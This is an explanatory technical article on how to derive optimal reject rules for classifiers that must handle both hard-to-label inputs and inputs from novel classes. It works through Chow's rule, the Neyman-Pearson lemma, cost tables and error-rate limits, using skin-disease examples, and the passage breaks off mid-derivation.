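# Optimal rejection rules for classifiers that face both misclassification and novel classes

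## What is being decided when a classifier rejects an input?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, even when no label fits. A classifier with a reject option can decline to give a label, usually so that a person can take over the case. This is also called abstention, and the idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed characters. Rejection can be justified when an input belongs to a familiar class but is hard to label, or when it belongs to a class that was missing from the training data. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, with different theories and tests. Since 2021, some researchers have looked for a single rule that handles both with the lowest expected loss.

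*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren et al., 2021), for example, starts from a Google system that sorts photographs of skin into 26 common conditions. Those conditions make up about 80% of the cases in the remote-consultation data behind the system, and the other 20% are spread over hundreds of rarer conditions. In the 14,427 cases used in the study, 199 conditions had fewer than the 100 cases required for a separate class, and some of them appeared only once.

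Suppose such a classifier has eczema and psoriasis on its list and receives two photographs. One is a blurred picture of eczema that could as easily be psoriasis. The other is sharp and well lit, and shows a disease that is not on the list but looks much like eczema. A dermatologist should probably see both patients, but for very different reasons, and a program that is good at rejecting one of these photographs may accept the other.

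### Known inputs, novel inputs and how to measure a rejector

A known input comes from the distribution that supplied the training data (in-distribution, or ID, in most papers). A novel input comes from some other distribution (out-of-distribution, or OOD), typically from a class absent from training. Some papers make the absent class part of the definition. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis) counts an input as novel only if its source shares no labels with the training set, as when a classifier of pets receives a picture of a car. Under that definition, a photo of eczema taken with an unusual camera is not novel to a classifier trained on eczema, even if it looks very different from the training images. The mathematics below requires only that a second distribution exists.

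Known inputs have density p(x), and novel ones have density q(x). Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, model the inputs seen in deployment as a mixture of the two. With probability π, the next input is novel and comes from q. Otherwise it is known, comes from p, and has a true label on the list. If a clinic's patients resemble the Google data, π is about 0.2. In most settings nobody knows π precisely, and it can drift.

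The classifier assigns a label to x, and the rejector determines whether the system outputs that label. Let a(x) be the probability that the rejector accepts x. In practice a(x) is nearly always 0 or 1, and values in between matter only for inputs exactly on a threshold.

Two quantities describe an input. The conditional risk r(x) is the probability that the proposed label is wrong, given that x is a known input. For the best possible classifier, r(x) equals 1 minus the largest true class probability. If 55% of known inputs that look like the blurred photograph are eczema and 40% are psoriasis, the best label is eczema and r(x) is 0.45. The density ratio g(x) = q(x)/p(x) compares how often novel and known inputs look like x. Where p(x) is zero, g(x) is infinite by convention. The odds that x is novel rather than known are o(x) = π g(x)/(1 − π), where π is the share of novel inputs. At π =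 0.2, the odds are a quarter of g(x).

The definition of r(x) assumes that the input belongs to a known class, which is easy to overlook. Perhaps 97% of the known inputs that look like the sharp photograph of the unlisted disease are eczema, so r(x) is 0.03. That figure is correct, but it doesn't measure how likely the photograph is to show a listed disease.

Three rates describe a rejector as a whole:

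- The known acceptance rate is the fraction of known inputs that it accepts, ∫ p(x) a(x) dx. Papers call this the true positive rate.
- The novel acceptance rate is the fraction of novel inputs that it wrongly accepts, ∫ q(x) a(x) dx, or the false positive rate.
- The selective risk is the error rate on accepted known inputs, ∫ p(x) r(x) a(x) dx divided by the known acceptance rate.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 cases, 800 known and 200 novel. The rejector accepts 720 of the known cases, of which the classifier mislabels 72, and 40 of the novel ones. The known acceptance rate is then 0.9, the novel acceptance rate is 0.2, and the selective risk, which covers only the accepted known cases, is 0.1. Every accepted novel case also gets a wrong label, so 112 of the 760 labels are wrong, or nearly 15%. Xia and Bouganis count both kinds of mistake in their version of selective risk, so their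 numbers depend on π. The three rates above do not, which is convenient when π is unknown.

### Chow's rule

We assume for now that every input comes from a known class. A wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of c. Accepting an input x has an expected loss of r(x), while rejecting it has a loss of c. Chow's rule minimizes expected loss by rejecting x when r(x) exceeds c.

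Adding up over all inputs changes nothing. The expected cost of any rejector is

∫ p(x) [a(x) r(x) + (1 − a(x)) c] dx = c + ∫ p(x) a(x) [r(x) − c] dx.

The last integral is smallest when the rejector accepts wherever r(x) is below c and rejects wherever it is above c. Where the two are equal, either choice gives the same expected loss. The classifier should propose the most probable label, since that makes r(x) as small as possible at every x. The rejector should never reject if c is above the largest possible value of r(x). With 26 classes, that value is about 0.96, because the most probable label has probability at least 1/26.

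Costs can be hard to state, since a missed diagnosis and ten minutes of a doctor's time are not measured in the same unit. A designer can instead cap the selective risk and accept as many inputs as possible, or fix the share of inputs to accept and minimise the selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best rejector still puts a threshold on r(x) in both cases.

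Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate of the optimal system follows directly from how often it rejects. Fukunaga and Kessell described a use for this in a 1972 paper, reprinted with Chow's in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, edited by Agrawala (1977). Inputs whose conditional risk r(x) is near 0.1 produce errors about a tenth of the time, those near 0.2 a fifth of the time, and so on up to the threshold. Anyone who trusts the class probabilities can therefore estimate the error rate from unlabelled inputs by recording r(x). The estimate fails when novel inputs arrive, because it assigns an accepted novel input an error probability of r(x) when the true probability is 1.

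### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Novelty detection on its own does not use the labels. It is a test between two hypotheses, that x came from p or that it came from q, and statisticians settled the best form of such a test long ago.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for a rule of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, rather than a way to know whether any single hypothesis is true. A rejector is also such a rule, so it can be optimal and still make the wrong decision about a particular patient. A test can fail by rejecting a true hypothesis or by accepting a false one. If the hypothesis is "x is known", the first error is a false alarm, whose rate is 1 minus the known acceptance rate, and the second is a miss, whose rate is the novel acceptance rate.

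By the lemma, the test that misses the fewest novel inputs at a fixed false-alarm rate rejects when the likelihood ratio, here g(x), exceeds a threshold. To prove this, let W be the region where g(x) is at least the threshold t, and let V be any other rejection region with the same false-alarm rate. Outside their overlap, W and V contain equal amounts of known probability. The novel probability is at least t times the known probability in the rest of W, but less than t times in the rest of V, since those points lie outside W. So W catches at least as many novel inputs as V.

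At the same false-alarm rate, a worse score misses more cases. One of Neyman and Pearson's examples tests whether the standard deviation of a normal population has doubled, using five measurements and a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the true mean is known, the best test uses deviations from that mean and misses a doubling 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which uses deviations from the sample's own average, misses it 49% of the time.

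The lemma requires both densities, and q is the hard one to get. Neyman and Pearson saw that the best rejection region can change with the alternative. A test for an increase in a normal mean should reject in the upper tail and a test for a decrease in the lower tail, so no single region is best against both. The best novelty score for a skin classifier therefore depends on which unlisted diseases appear.

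### What each result leaves out

The two photographs show the gap. The numbers are invented, with π = 0.2, a rejection cost of 0.2 for Chow's rule and a density-ratio threshold of 5.

| Photograph | r(x) | g(x) | Novelty odds o(x) | Chow's rule | Neyman-Pearson test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred eczema | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.05 | reject | accept |
| Sharp picture of an unlisted disease | 0.03 | 20 | 5 | accept | reject |

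Chow's rule has no term for q, so it accepts the second photograph based only on its conditional risk of 0.03. But the odds are five to one that the photograph is novel, so the label "eczema" would be wrong about 84% of the time.

The Neyman-Pearson test has no term for r, so it accepts the blurred photograph, whose label is close to a coin toss. It also treats all false alarms alike, which is a mistake here because rejecting a known input loses very little unless the classifier would have labelled it correctly. Neyman and Pearson wrote of false alarms that "it does not matter on which sample we make it", but qualified this in a footnote. They conceded that if the accepted samples are to serve some further purpose, other ideas of relative value may come in, and the problem is no longer simply one of telling two hypotheses apart. That qualification applies here because the accepted samples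 go on to be classified.

### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for rejecting an input: the model fails to capture the relation between inputs and labels (ambiguity rejection), or the input is too unlike anything in the training data (novelty rejection).

In their account, ambiguity has two sources, and more data of the same kind removes neither. Classes may overlap, so inputs that look identical can have different labels, often because a useful measurement is missing. The model may also have the wrong form, such as a straight line where the true boundary curves. For a trained classifier, r(x) includes errors from both sources, while for the best possible classifier it includes only those from overlap.

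Novelty has more varied causes: gaps in the training set, broken sensors, gradual drift in the data, or inputs designed to fool the classifier. It also corresponds less closely to g(x), because Hendrickx and colleagues define novelty by distance from the training examples, while g(x) compares two densities. A very rare presentation of eczema lies far from most training images, yet g(x) stays low if unlisted diseases hardly ever look like that. How well distance from the training data approximates g(x) depends on q.

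The two kinds of rejection also require different information. A novelty rejector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, without using the classifier's output. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that an ambiguity rejector has to use some information from the classifier.

Some systems report which kind of rejection has occurred. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) does so for two-class problems using conformal prediction, which outputs every label the data do not rule out at a chosen error level ε. The prediction is accepted if exactly one label remains. If both remain, the rejection is recorded as ambiguity, and if neither does, as novelty. In the exact version of the method, the set for a known input omits the true label with probability ε. An empty set always omits it, so known inputs are marked as novel with probability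 at most ε. This caps false alarms, as a Neyman–Pearson test does, but it does not guarantee that novel inputs are rarely missed. Whether the reason for a rejection should also change what happens next is a separate question, though a sharper photograph would plainly help the first patient more than the second.

### How the joint problem got its name

Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that researchers should test the two abilities together, and called the combined task unknown detection. Their example is a classifier of tigers and lions that must flag leopards, airplanes and also any lion it is about to call a tiger. Their new idea was that an input from a listed class also counts as unknown if the classifier gets it wrong. In 2022 Xia and Bouganis gave the task its current name, selective classification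 in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD), to stress that rejection is meant to protect the classifier's predictions. Neither paper derived the optimal rule. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived it and showed that Chow's rule and the density-ratio test are special cases. Franc, Prusa and Paplham reached the same form in 2023 from three statements of the problem, one with costs and two with limits on error rates. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, then proved it for a version close to Xia and Bouganis's, in which the designer sets a minimum known acceptance rate and minimises a weighted sum of selective risk and novel acceptance rate. In all of these results the optimal rejector adds a multiple of g(x) to r(x) and compares the sum with a threshold.

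## What is the best rule when each mistake has a known cost?

Comparing the expected cost of labelling an input with the expected cost of rejecting it gives a rule that applies a threshold to the sum of r(x) and a multiple of g(x). The costs determine both the multiple and the threshold.

### The costs

A label on a known input is either right or wrong, while any label on a novel input is wrong. The system can also reject either kind of input. That makes five outcomes:

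| Action | Known input | Novel input |
|---|---|---|
| Output a label | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | c_n |
| Reject | c_k | c_0 |

A wrong label on a known input has a cost of 1. This choice of unit doesn't affect the best decisions because, as Elkan (2001) noted in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, they stay the same when every cost is multiplied by the same positive number. The cost c_n can be above 1, since calling an unlisted cancer "eczema" may do far more harm than confusing eczema with psoriasis.

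The derivation requires one condition, c_n > c_0, which means that labelling a novel input costs more than rejecting it. Elkan similarly requires that, in any cost table, a wrong decision should cost more than the right one. If c_n were smaller than c_0, the best system would label inputs more readily the less they resembled the training data.

### Labelling or rejecting a single input

The decision about one input doesn't change the cost of any other, so the total expected cost is smallest when the system takes the action with the lower expected cost for each input x.

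Inputs that look like x arrive as known inputs with density (1 − π) p(x) and as novel inputs with density π q(x). The two actions contribute these expected costs:

label: (1 − π) p(x) r(x) + π q(x) c_n

reject: (1 − π) p(x) c_k + π q(x) c_0

Rejection is better when the first line exceeds the second. Moving the c_0 term to the left, dividing by (1 − π) p(x) and writing o(x) for the novelty odds gives the rule:

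reject when r(x) + (c_n − c_0) o(x) > c_k.

If the two sides are equal, either action is optimal. If p(x) is zero, every input that looks like x is novel, and the system should reject because c_n exceeds c_0.

Both sides of the inequality are costs per known input. For every known input that looks like x, there are on average o(x) novel ones that look the same. Labelling the whole group incurs a cost of r(x) from label errors, plus an extra c_n − c_0 for each novel input. Rejecting the group incurs a cost of c_k. Only the difference c_n − c_0 matters because a novel input incurs at least c_0 whether it is labelled or rejected.

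Adding up over all inputs gives the expected cost of any rejector, where a(x) is again the probability of accepting x:

(1 − π) c_k + π c_0 + (1 − π) ∫ p(x) a(x) [r(x) + (c_n − c_0) o(x) − c_k] dx.

This form leaves out inputs with p(x) = 0, which the system should always reject. The first two terms are the cost of rejecting everything. As with Chow's rule, the integral is smallest when the system accepts exactly the inputs for which the bracket is negative.

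The costs may also vary with x, because the rule makes its comparison separately at each x. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of that payment. A clinic could likewise set a higher c_n for patients with a history of skin cancer.

Moving the novelty term to the other side gives r(x) > c_k − (c_n − c_0) o(x) as the condition for rejecting x. Narasimhan and colleagues describe this optimal rule as a confidence threshold that varies by input. It is Chow's rule with a tolerance for label errors that shrinks as the novelty odds rise. Once o(x) exceeds c_k/(c_n − c_0), the tolerance is negative, so the system should reject x even if the label would be certain for a known input.

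### Four inputs

Let c_k = 0.2, c_n = 1, c_0 = 0 and π = 0.1. The novelty odds are then g(x)/9, and the score is r(x) + o(x).

| Input | r(x) | g(x) | o(x) | Score | Decision at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.106 | accept |
| B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.261 | reject |
| C | 0.02 | 18 | 2 | 2.02 | reject |
| D | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | reject |

Input B almost certainly belongs to a known class, but it is unclear which one, so Chow's rule alone would reject it. Input C would be easy to label if it belonged to a known class, but it is twice as likely to be novel as known.

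Rejecting input D is better than labelling it, even though its conditional risk and novelty odds are both below 0.2. Novel inputs look like D slightly less often than known ones do, since g(x) is below 1. If 1,100 inputs look like D, of which 1,000 are known and 100 novel, labelling them all mislabels 150 known inputs and labels 100 novel ones, for a total cost of 250. Rejecting them all costs 0.2 for each known input and nothing for the novel ones, for a total of 200.

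A system with two separate filters, one rejecting inputs with r(x) above 0.2 and the other rejecting inputs with o(x) above 0.2, would wrongly accept D because D passes both. The worst case is an input just under both cutoffs, where labelling costs nearly 0.4 per known input and rejecting costs 0.2. Stricter cutoffs would make the system reject inputs it should accept. With both at 0.1, it correctly rejects D but also rejects an input with r(x) = 0.15 and no chance of being novel.

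Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, criticise an even simpler practice they call reject-or-classify, which abstains when the model lacks knowledge about an input and classifies everything else. With a cutoff of 0.2 on o(x) as the test for lack of knowledge, it would accept both B and D. They object that it keeps the sources of uncertainty apart, and their method for combining them did better on a range of tests built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their measure of missing knowledge may differ from the novelty odds, so the result supports combining the two kinds of doubt but does not test this particular sum.

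The decisions also depend on π, the share of novel inputs. If π changes but the distributions of known and novel inputs stay the same, the odds that an input is novel change by the same factor at every x. Elkan proved the matching formula for updating class probabilities when the base rate of a class changes. Raising π from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies all the odds by 2.25. With the costs held fixed, the rule would reject A if π rose above about 23%, accept D if π fell below about 5%, and reject B at any π.

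### Why the best classifier stays the same

The choice of label affects the cost of labelling x only through r(x), because a novel input costs c_n whatever label it gets. The best label is therefore the most probable one among known inputs, as under Chow's rule, and does not depend on q, π or the rejection costs. An engineer can train the classifier on known inputs alone and then adjust only the rejector when the novel inputs change.

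The same comparison works for a trained classifier that does not always choose the best label. Here r(x) is the probability that the classifier's label is wrong, and the rule is the best rejector for that classifier.

Some label errors can be worse than others. Franc and colleagues' 2023 paper on reject option models allows a separate loss for each pair of true and predicted labels. The quantity r(x) then becomes the expected loss of the best label, which may no longer be the most probable one. For example, if missing a melanoma carries a high enough loss, the best output might be "melanoma" even when a harmless mole is more likely.

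The argument assumes that all labels are equally harmful on a novel input. That may be false, since one wrong label could send a patient home and another could send them to a specialist. With a cost c_n(y) for each label y, the best label minimises its error probability plus o(x) times c_n(y), so in principle the chance that an input is novel can change which label is best.

If c_k is below 0.5 and labelling a novel input never costs less than rejecting it, the most probable label is still the only one that the system ever outputs. Any other label has probability at most 0.5, so its expected cost per known input is at least 0.5, and the system would reject the input rather than output that label. The rejector should use the value of c_n for the most probable label.

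### The two published versions

Franc and colleagues prove the same rule as their Theorem 1, writing ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ for c_k, c_n and c_0. Their proof also splits the expected cost into a contribution from each x, then picks the action with the lower expected cost at each x.

Narasimhan and colleagues start from a weighted sum of three probabilities:

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P(wrong label and accepted | known) + c_in · P(rejected | known) + c_out · P(accepted | novel).

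Their Lemma 3.1 states that the best rejector declines x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) r(x) + c_out g(x) > c_in,

and also whenever p(x) is zero. Dividing by 1 − c_in − c_out gives the same rule in other symbols:

| Quantity | Franc and colleagues | Narasimhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| c_k, the threshold | ε₁ | c_in/(1 − c_in − c_out) |
| (c_n − c_0) π/(1 − π), the multiple of g(x) | (ε₂ − ε₃) π/(1 − π) | c_out/(1 − c_in − c_out) |

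The share π doesn't appear in the second version because each probability refers to known inputs alone or to novel inputs alone. The weight c_out therefore has to reflect both the cost of a mistake on a novel input and how often novel inputs arrive. If π doubles, an engineer using this version has to change the weights, even though no single mistake costs more. In their proof, Narasimhan and colleagues can assume a population that is half known and half novel because the weights already account for the real mixture.

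For the four inputs, the weights on the three probabilities are 45/59, 9/59 and 5/59. Input D scores 11.25/59, which is above the threshold of 9/59, so the system still rejects it.

The two versions also show that the three costs and the share of novel inputs affect decisions only through the threshold and the multiple of g(x). Similarly, Elkan found that in ordinary two-class problems, a table of four costs reduces to one probability threshold.

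### Special cases

**No novel inputs.** When π = 0, the novelty odds are zero and the rule is Chow's, which rejects when r(x) exceeds c_k. In the notation of Narasimhan and colleagues, this is the case c_out = 0, with threshold c_in/(1 − c_in). Their condition also covers settings where novel inputs are common but labelling one costs no more than rejecting it. Chow's rule is still optimal there because the system gains nothing by detecting novel inputs.

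**Free label errors.** Let a label error cost e instead of 1. The score becomes e·r(x) + (c_n − c_0) o(x), and at e = 0 the rule is to reject when

g(x) > c_k (1 − π) / ((c_n − c_0) π).

This is a density-ratio test of the Neyman-Pearson form, except that the threshold comes from the costs rather than from a permitted false-alarm rate. For the four inputs, these costs give a threshold of 1.8 on g(x), so the test would reject only C.

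Narasimhan and colleagues get this case by setting c_in + c_out = 1, which leaves no weight for label errors. If a label error is instead the unit of cost, this case is only reached in the limit as the other costs grow without bound. In an earlier version of their paper, they expressed the same test using the probability that x is novel, for problems where the novel inputs form one missing class. A threshold of 1.8 on g(x) corresponds to a probability of 1/6.

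**One price for every rejection and one for every wrong label.** Suppose a rejected case always goes to the same doctor for the same ten minutes, so c_0 = c_k, and a wrong label does the same harm whether the input is known or novel, so c_n = 1. The rule is then

r(x) + (1 − c_k) o(x) > c_k.

Write n(x) = o(x)/(1 + o(x)) for the probability that x is novel. Multiplying both sides by 1 − n(x) and collecting the terms in c_k gives

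(1 − n(x)) r(x) + n(x) > c_k.

The left side is the probability that the output label is wrong in the deployment population, counting any label on a novel input as wrong. The rule is therefore Chow's rule applied to that whole population. The system rejects when no known label has probability at least 1 − c_k, where the probabilities are calculated with the novel class as one of the possible classes.

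When c_k = 0.2, the rule assigns a label only if its probability is at least 0.8. The best label for D has probability 0.85 among known inputs, but 1 in 11 inputs that look like D is novel, so its overall probability is 0.77. The best labels for A, B and C have overall probabilities of 0.90, 0.74 and 0.33. The rule therefore labels A and rejects B, C and D, as it did before c_0 rose from 0 to 0.2.

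With these costs, the reason for an error doesn't matter. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) similarly models correct predictions with one distribution and wrong ones with another, without distinguishing between kinds of shift in the data. The likelihood ratio of wrong to correct predictions rises with the probability of error, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on that probability. This approach fits when a wrong label costs the same on every input, but not when, for example, giving a novel disease a known disease's label is much worse than confusing two known diseases.

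**Rejection as a diagnosis.** Some systems treat rejection as a claim that the input belongs to no known class, and that claim can be wrong. *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2023), for example, groups all novel classes into a single extra label. If every wrong answer costs 1 and every right one costs 0, then c_k = 1, c_n = 1 and c_0 = 0. The rule becomes to reject when o(x) > 1 − r(x), that is, when the novel class is more probable than the best known label.

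Of the four inputs, only C meets that condition. The system would label B despite its 25% risk of error, because calling a known input novel would be as bad as mislabeling it. Rejection is worthwhile here only because of the novelty term. Chow's rule would never reject anything at c_k = 1, because r(x) cannot exceed 1.

Such a system may still need to hand its least reliable answers, including rejections, to a person. In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) score how unreliable each answer is for systems that match faces, voices or texts against a gallery of known classes. They separate false acceptance of an unknown input, false rejection of a known one and misidentification. When these errors have equal costs, the score for an accepted input is the chance that it is unknown plus the chance that it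 belongs to another known class. The score for a rejected input is the chance that it is known plus a penalty, which is large when the input does not point to any particular unknown class. The penalty is meant to flag cases such as a badly blurred photograph of a known face, which can look almost certainly unknown.

Erlygin and colleagues also warn against replacing the probability of error with a general measure of spread such as entropy. With three or more classes, the two can rank inputs differently. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have lower entropy than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the best guess is wrong 50% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second. The optimal rule uses the probability of error, so a rejector that uses entropy can make the wrong choice even if its class probabilities are perfect.

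### Choosing the costs

Elkan mainly warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The example is a table published with a German credit dataset, in which lending to a customer who defaults costs 5, the lost principal. Refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1, the forgone profit, and either correct decision costs 0. But a refused loan leaves the bank's assets unchanged whoever the customer is, so both refusals should have the same cost.

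The mistake distorts the totals. A bank with one customer of each of the four types ends up 8 units worse off than a bank with four customers who borrow and repay, but the difference in the table is 6. The mistake does not change the lending decisions, because in the table, as in reality, lending to a defaulter costs 5 more than refusing, and lending to a customer who repays costs 1 less.

The rejection rule also stays the same when known and novel inputs have different starting points, because it uses only the difference between actions on the same kind of input. Using different starting points for two actions on the same kind of input does distort the rule. A designer might set c_n = 1 for the harm of wrongly labeling a novel input and c_0 = 0 because rejecting it was correct. If a doctor still has to spend the same 0.2 of time on the case, the true difference is 0.8, and the rule gives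 novelty 25% too much weight.

The costs of the four inputs therefore make sense only if catching a novel disease brings a benefit that offsets the doctor's time. Elkan's card-payment example includes a benefit of this kind. Refusing a fraudulent payment earns the bank $20 because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer. Whether such a benefit exists doesn't matter much for the four inputs, as D still scores 0.23 with a difference of 0.8.

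A designer must also decide whether an unavoidable error should count. All the rules so far assign a loss of 1 to a wrong label, even when no classifier could have done better. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) builds on a 2025 proposal by Franc and Paplhám that the system abstain when it expects to do much worse than the best possible predictor. Under that standard, a classifier that already matches the best predictor would label a photograph that is equally likely to show eczema or psoriasis. This suits a designer who wants to know where more training data would help, but it is a poor standard for a clinic, where a wrong label harms the patient even if no one could have avoided it.

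Even a designer who avoids these mistakes may be unable to fill in the table, since its entries often have no common unit.

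## What is the best rule when limits on error rates replace costs?

Costs often lack a common unit. When a program estimates a patient's age, for example, its errors are measured in years, while a rejected case takes up minutes of a doctor's time. In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues therefore replaced costs with limits on the two acceptance rates.

Limits can be easier to state than costs. A clinic may know that its doctors can take over at most a fifth of the ordinary cases, and may decide that the system should assign a label to at most a fifth of the cases whose disease is unlisted. The best rule has the same form as under costs, but the multiple of g(x) and the threshold depend on the limits and on the distributions of known and novel inputs.

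### A floor and a ceiling

Let t be the lowest known acceptance rate that the designer will allow, and u the highest novel acceptance rate. The problem is to choose the acceptance probabilities a(x) that minimise the selective risk

∫ p(x) r(x) a(x) dx / ∫ p(x) a(x) dx

subject to ∫ p(x) a(x) dx ≥ t and ∫ q(x) a(x) dx ≤ u.

The best classifier is the same as before.

Suppose a rejector accepts known inputs at a rate A that is higher than t. Multiplying every a(x) by t/A scales the numerator and denominator of the selective risk by the same factor, so the selective risk stays the same and the novel acceptance rate falls. Therefore, if an optimal rejector exists, one exists that accepts exactly a fraction t of the known inputs. For such rejectors the denominator is fixed, so minimising the selective risk is the same as minimising its numerator, the probability that a known input is accepted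 and mislabelled.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns each limit into a price. Let λ be the credit for accepting known inputs and μ ≥ 0 the charge for accepting novel ones. The quantity to minimise becomes

∫ p r a dx − λ(∫ p a dx − t) + μ(∫ q a dx − u) = ∫ p a [r + μ g − λ] dx + λt − μu.

As under costs, the system should accept wherever the bracket is negative, so the rule is to

reject when r(x) + μ g(x) > λ.

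A rejector of this form solves the original problem if it accepts exactly a fraction t of the known inputs and a fraction u of the novel ones. Any other rejector with the same acceptance rate on known inputs cannot have a smaller integral, so it can make fewer errors only by accepting more novel inputs, which would exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling is loose enough to have no effect, μ is zero and the rule is Chow's.

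Franc and colleagues use a geometric argument to show that suitable values of λ and μ exist. They plot each input as a point, with g(x) on the horizontal axis and r(x) on the vertical one. If a rejector accepts one input but rejects another with a lower r(x) and no higher g(x), it is not optimal, because swapping equal amounts of known probability between them would reduce errors without accepting more novel inputs. A similar swap rules out accepting a point that lies above and to the right of the line between two rejected points. The straight line r = λ − μg therefore separates the accepted points from the rejected ones, apart from points on the line itself.

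Their paper also states that every optimal rejector with a nonzero selective risk accepts known inputs at exactly the floor. This claim is too strong. If r(x) is 0.1 everywhere, every rejector has a selective risk of 0.1, including those that accept more than the floor requires. This does not affect the rule, because the derivation needs only one optimal rejector that accepts at exactly the floor.

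### A four-cell example

Suppose inputs fall into four cells, and the system cannot distinguish inputs within the same cell. The designer wants to accept at least 80% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones.

| Cell | Share of known inputs | Share of novel inputs | r(x) | g(x) | Score r + μg | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.3625 | 87.5% |
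| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.67 | 0.3625 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 12 | 2.35 | 0% |

We can start by accepting all of cells 1 and 2. This meets the floor exactly, with a selective risk of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. It accepts 15% of novel inputs, which is 5 percentage points below the limit.

The system can use that allowance to reject some of cell 2, where labels are often wrong, and accept an equal amount of known-class probability from cell 3, where they rarely are. For each unit of probability exchanged, errors fall by 0.25, the difference in r(x), and novel acceptance rises by 1.33, the difference in g(x). The allowance therefore permits an exchange of 0.0375, which is an eighth of cell 2 and a quarter of cell 3. This lowers the selective risk to 0.113.

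The same exchange gives the multipliers. The multiplier μ is the drop in errors per unit of extra novel acceptance, which is 0.25/1.33 = 0.1875. The two cells in the exchange must have equal scores, so λ = 0.30 + 0.1875 × 0.33 = 0.3625. Raising the ceiling from 20% to 21% would lower the selective risk by about 0.0023.

Ranking inputs by either quantity alone gives a worse result. A rejector that ranks by the density ratio accepts cell 1, then cell 2, and has a selective risk of 0.125 at the floor. It can lower this to 0.122 by also accepting a fifth of cell 3. A rejector that ranks by r(x) accepts cell 3 right after cell 1 and reaches the ceiling with only 59% of known inputs accepted, so it cannot meet both limits.

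Some pairs of limits are impossible for any rejector to meet. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, any rejector that accepts 80% of known inputs here must also accept at least 15% of novel ones. Franc and colleagues suggest plotting the achievable pairs before setting the limits. Loosening the ceiling to 35% would let the system accept all of cell 3 and half of cell 2, for a selective risk of 0.078. Lowering the risk further would require accepting inputs from cell 4, where most novel inputs are. Reaching 0.066, the lowest risk possible at this floor, would mean accepting 93% of novel inputs.

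### Randomisation at the boundary

Cells 2 and 3 both score exactly λ, and the best rejector accepts a random part of each. A rejector that had to accept or reject each cell as a whole would do worse. Its best option would be to accept cells 1 and 2, with a selective risk of 0.125, because adding all of cell 3 would raise novel acceptance to 40% and dropping cell 2 would violate the floor.

The two cells need different acceptance probabilities because the rejector has to meet two limits exactly. Franc and colleagues prove that, among inputs on the boundary, the acceptance probability need only depend on g(x). The system can accept every boundary input whose density ratio lies between two values, accept a fraction of those at each of the two values, and reject the rest. In the example, cells 2 and 3 are at the two values, and no cell lies between them. For a finite set of inputs, a linear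 program finds the right fractions.

Random choices matter most when scores are coarse, as when a system sorts patients into a few risk levels. When inputs vary continuously, the probability that one falls exactly on the boundary is usually zero, so a plain threshold is optimal. Franc and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem. Three known classes have normal distributions centred at −1, 1 and 3, and novel inputs cluster tightly around 3, the centre of the third class. With a floor of 70% and a ceiling of 20%, ranking by the density ratio alone gives a selective risk of 0.157. A fixed multiple of 0.2 gives 0.143, and the best multiple gives 0.133. Ranking by r(x) alone fails again because the novel inputs are in a region where known inputs are easy to label. It reaches the ceiling at a known acceptance rate of 58%, below the floor.

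In practice the designer has to find μ and λ from a validation sample. Franc and colleagues try 360 directions for the separating line. For each direction, they sort the examples by score, check every possible threshold, and keep the rejector with the lowest selective risk that meets both limits on the sample.

### A floor on precision

A designer who knows π, the share of novel inputs, may prefer to limit the makeup of the accepted group. The precision of a rejector is the fraction of accepted inputs that are known. If the known acceptance rate is t, requiring a precision of at least k is the same as setting the ceiling

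u = t (1 − π)(1 − k) / (π k).

Scaling down every acceptance probability leaves precision unchanged, so the earlier argument still applies and the optimal rule has the same form. In Franc and colleagues' one-dimensional problem, π is 0.25 and a precision of 0.9 corresponds to a ceiling of 23%. This is slightly looser than 20%, so the best selective risk falls from 0.133 to 0.129.

This version is sensitive to π. At π = 0.2, the best rejector for the four cells has a precision of 0.94. If novel inputs became half of the total, its precision would drop to 0.8. Restoring it to 0.94 at the same floor would require accepting only 5% of novel inputs, which no rejector can do with these cells.

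### A weight instead of a ceiling

In their 2024 paper, Franc and colleagues keep the floor on known acceptance and replace the ceiling with a weight w between 0 and 1. The designer minimises

(1 − w) × selective risk + w × novel acceptance rate

subject to a known acceptance rate of at least t. Fixing that rate at t, as before, turns the objective into

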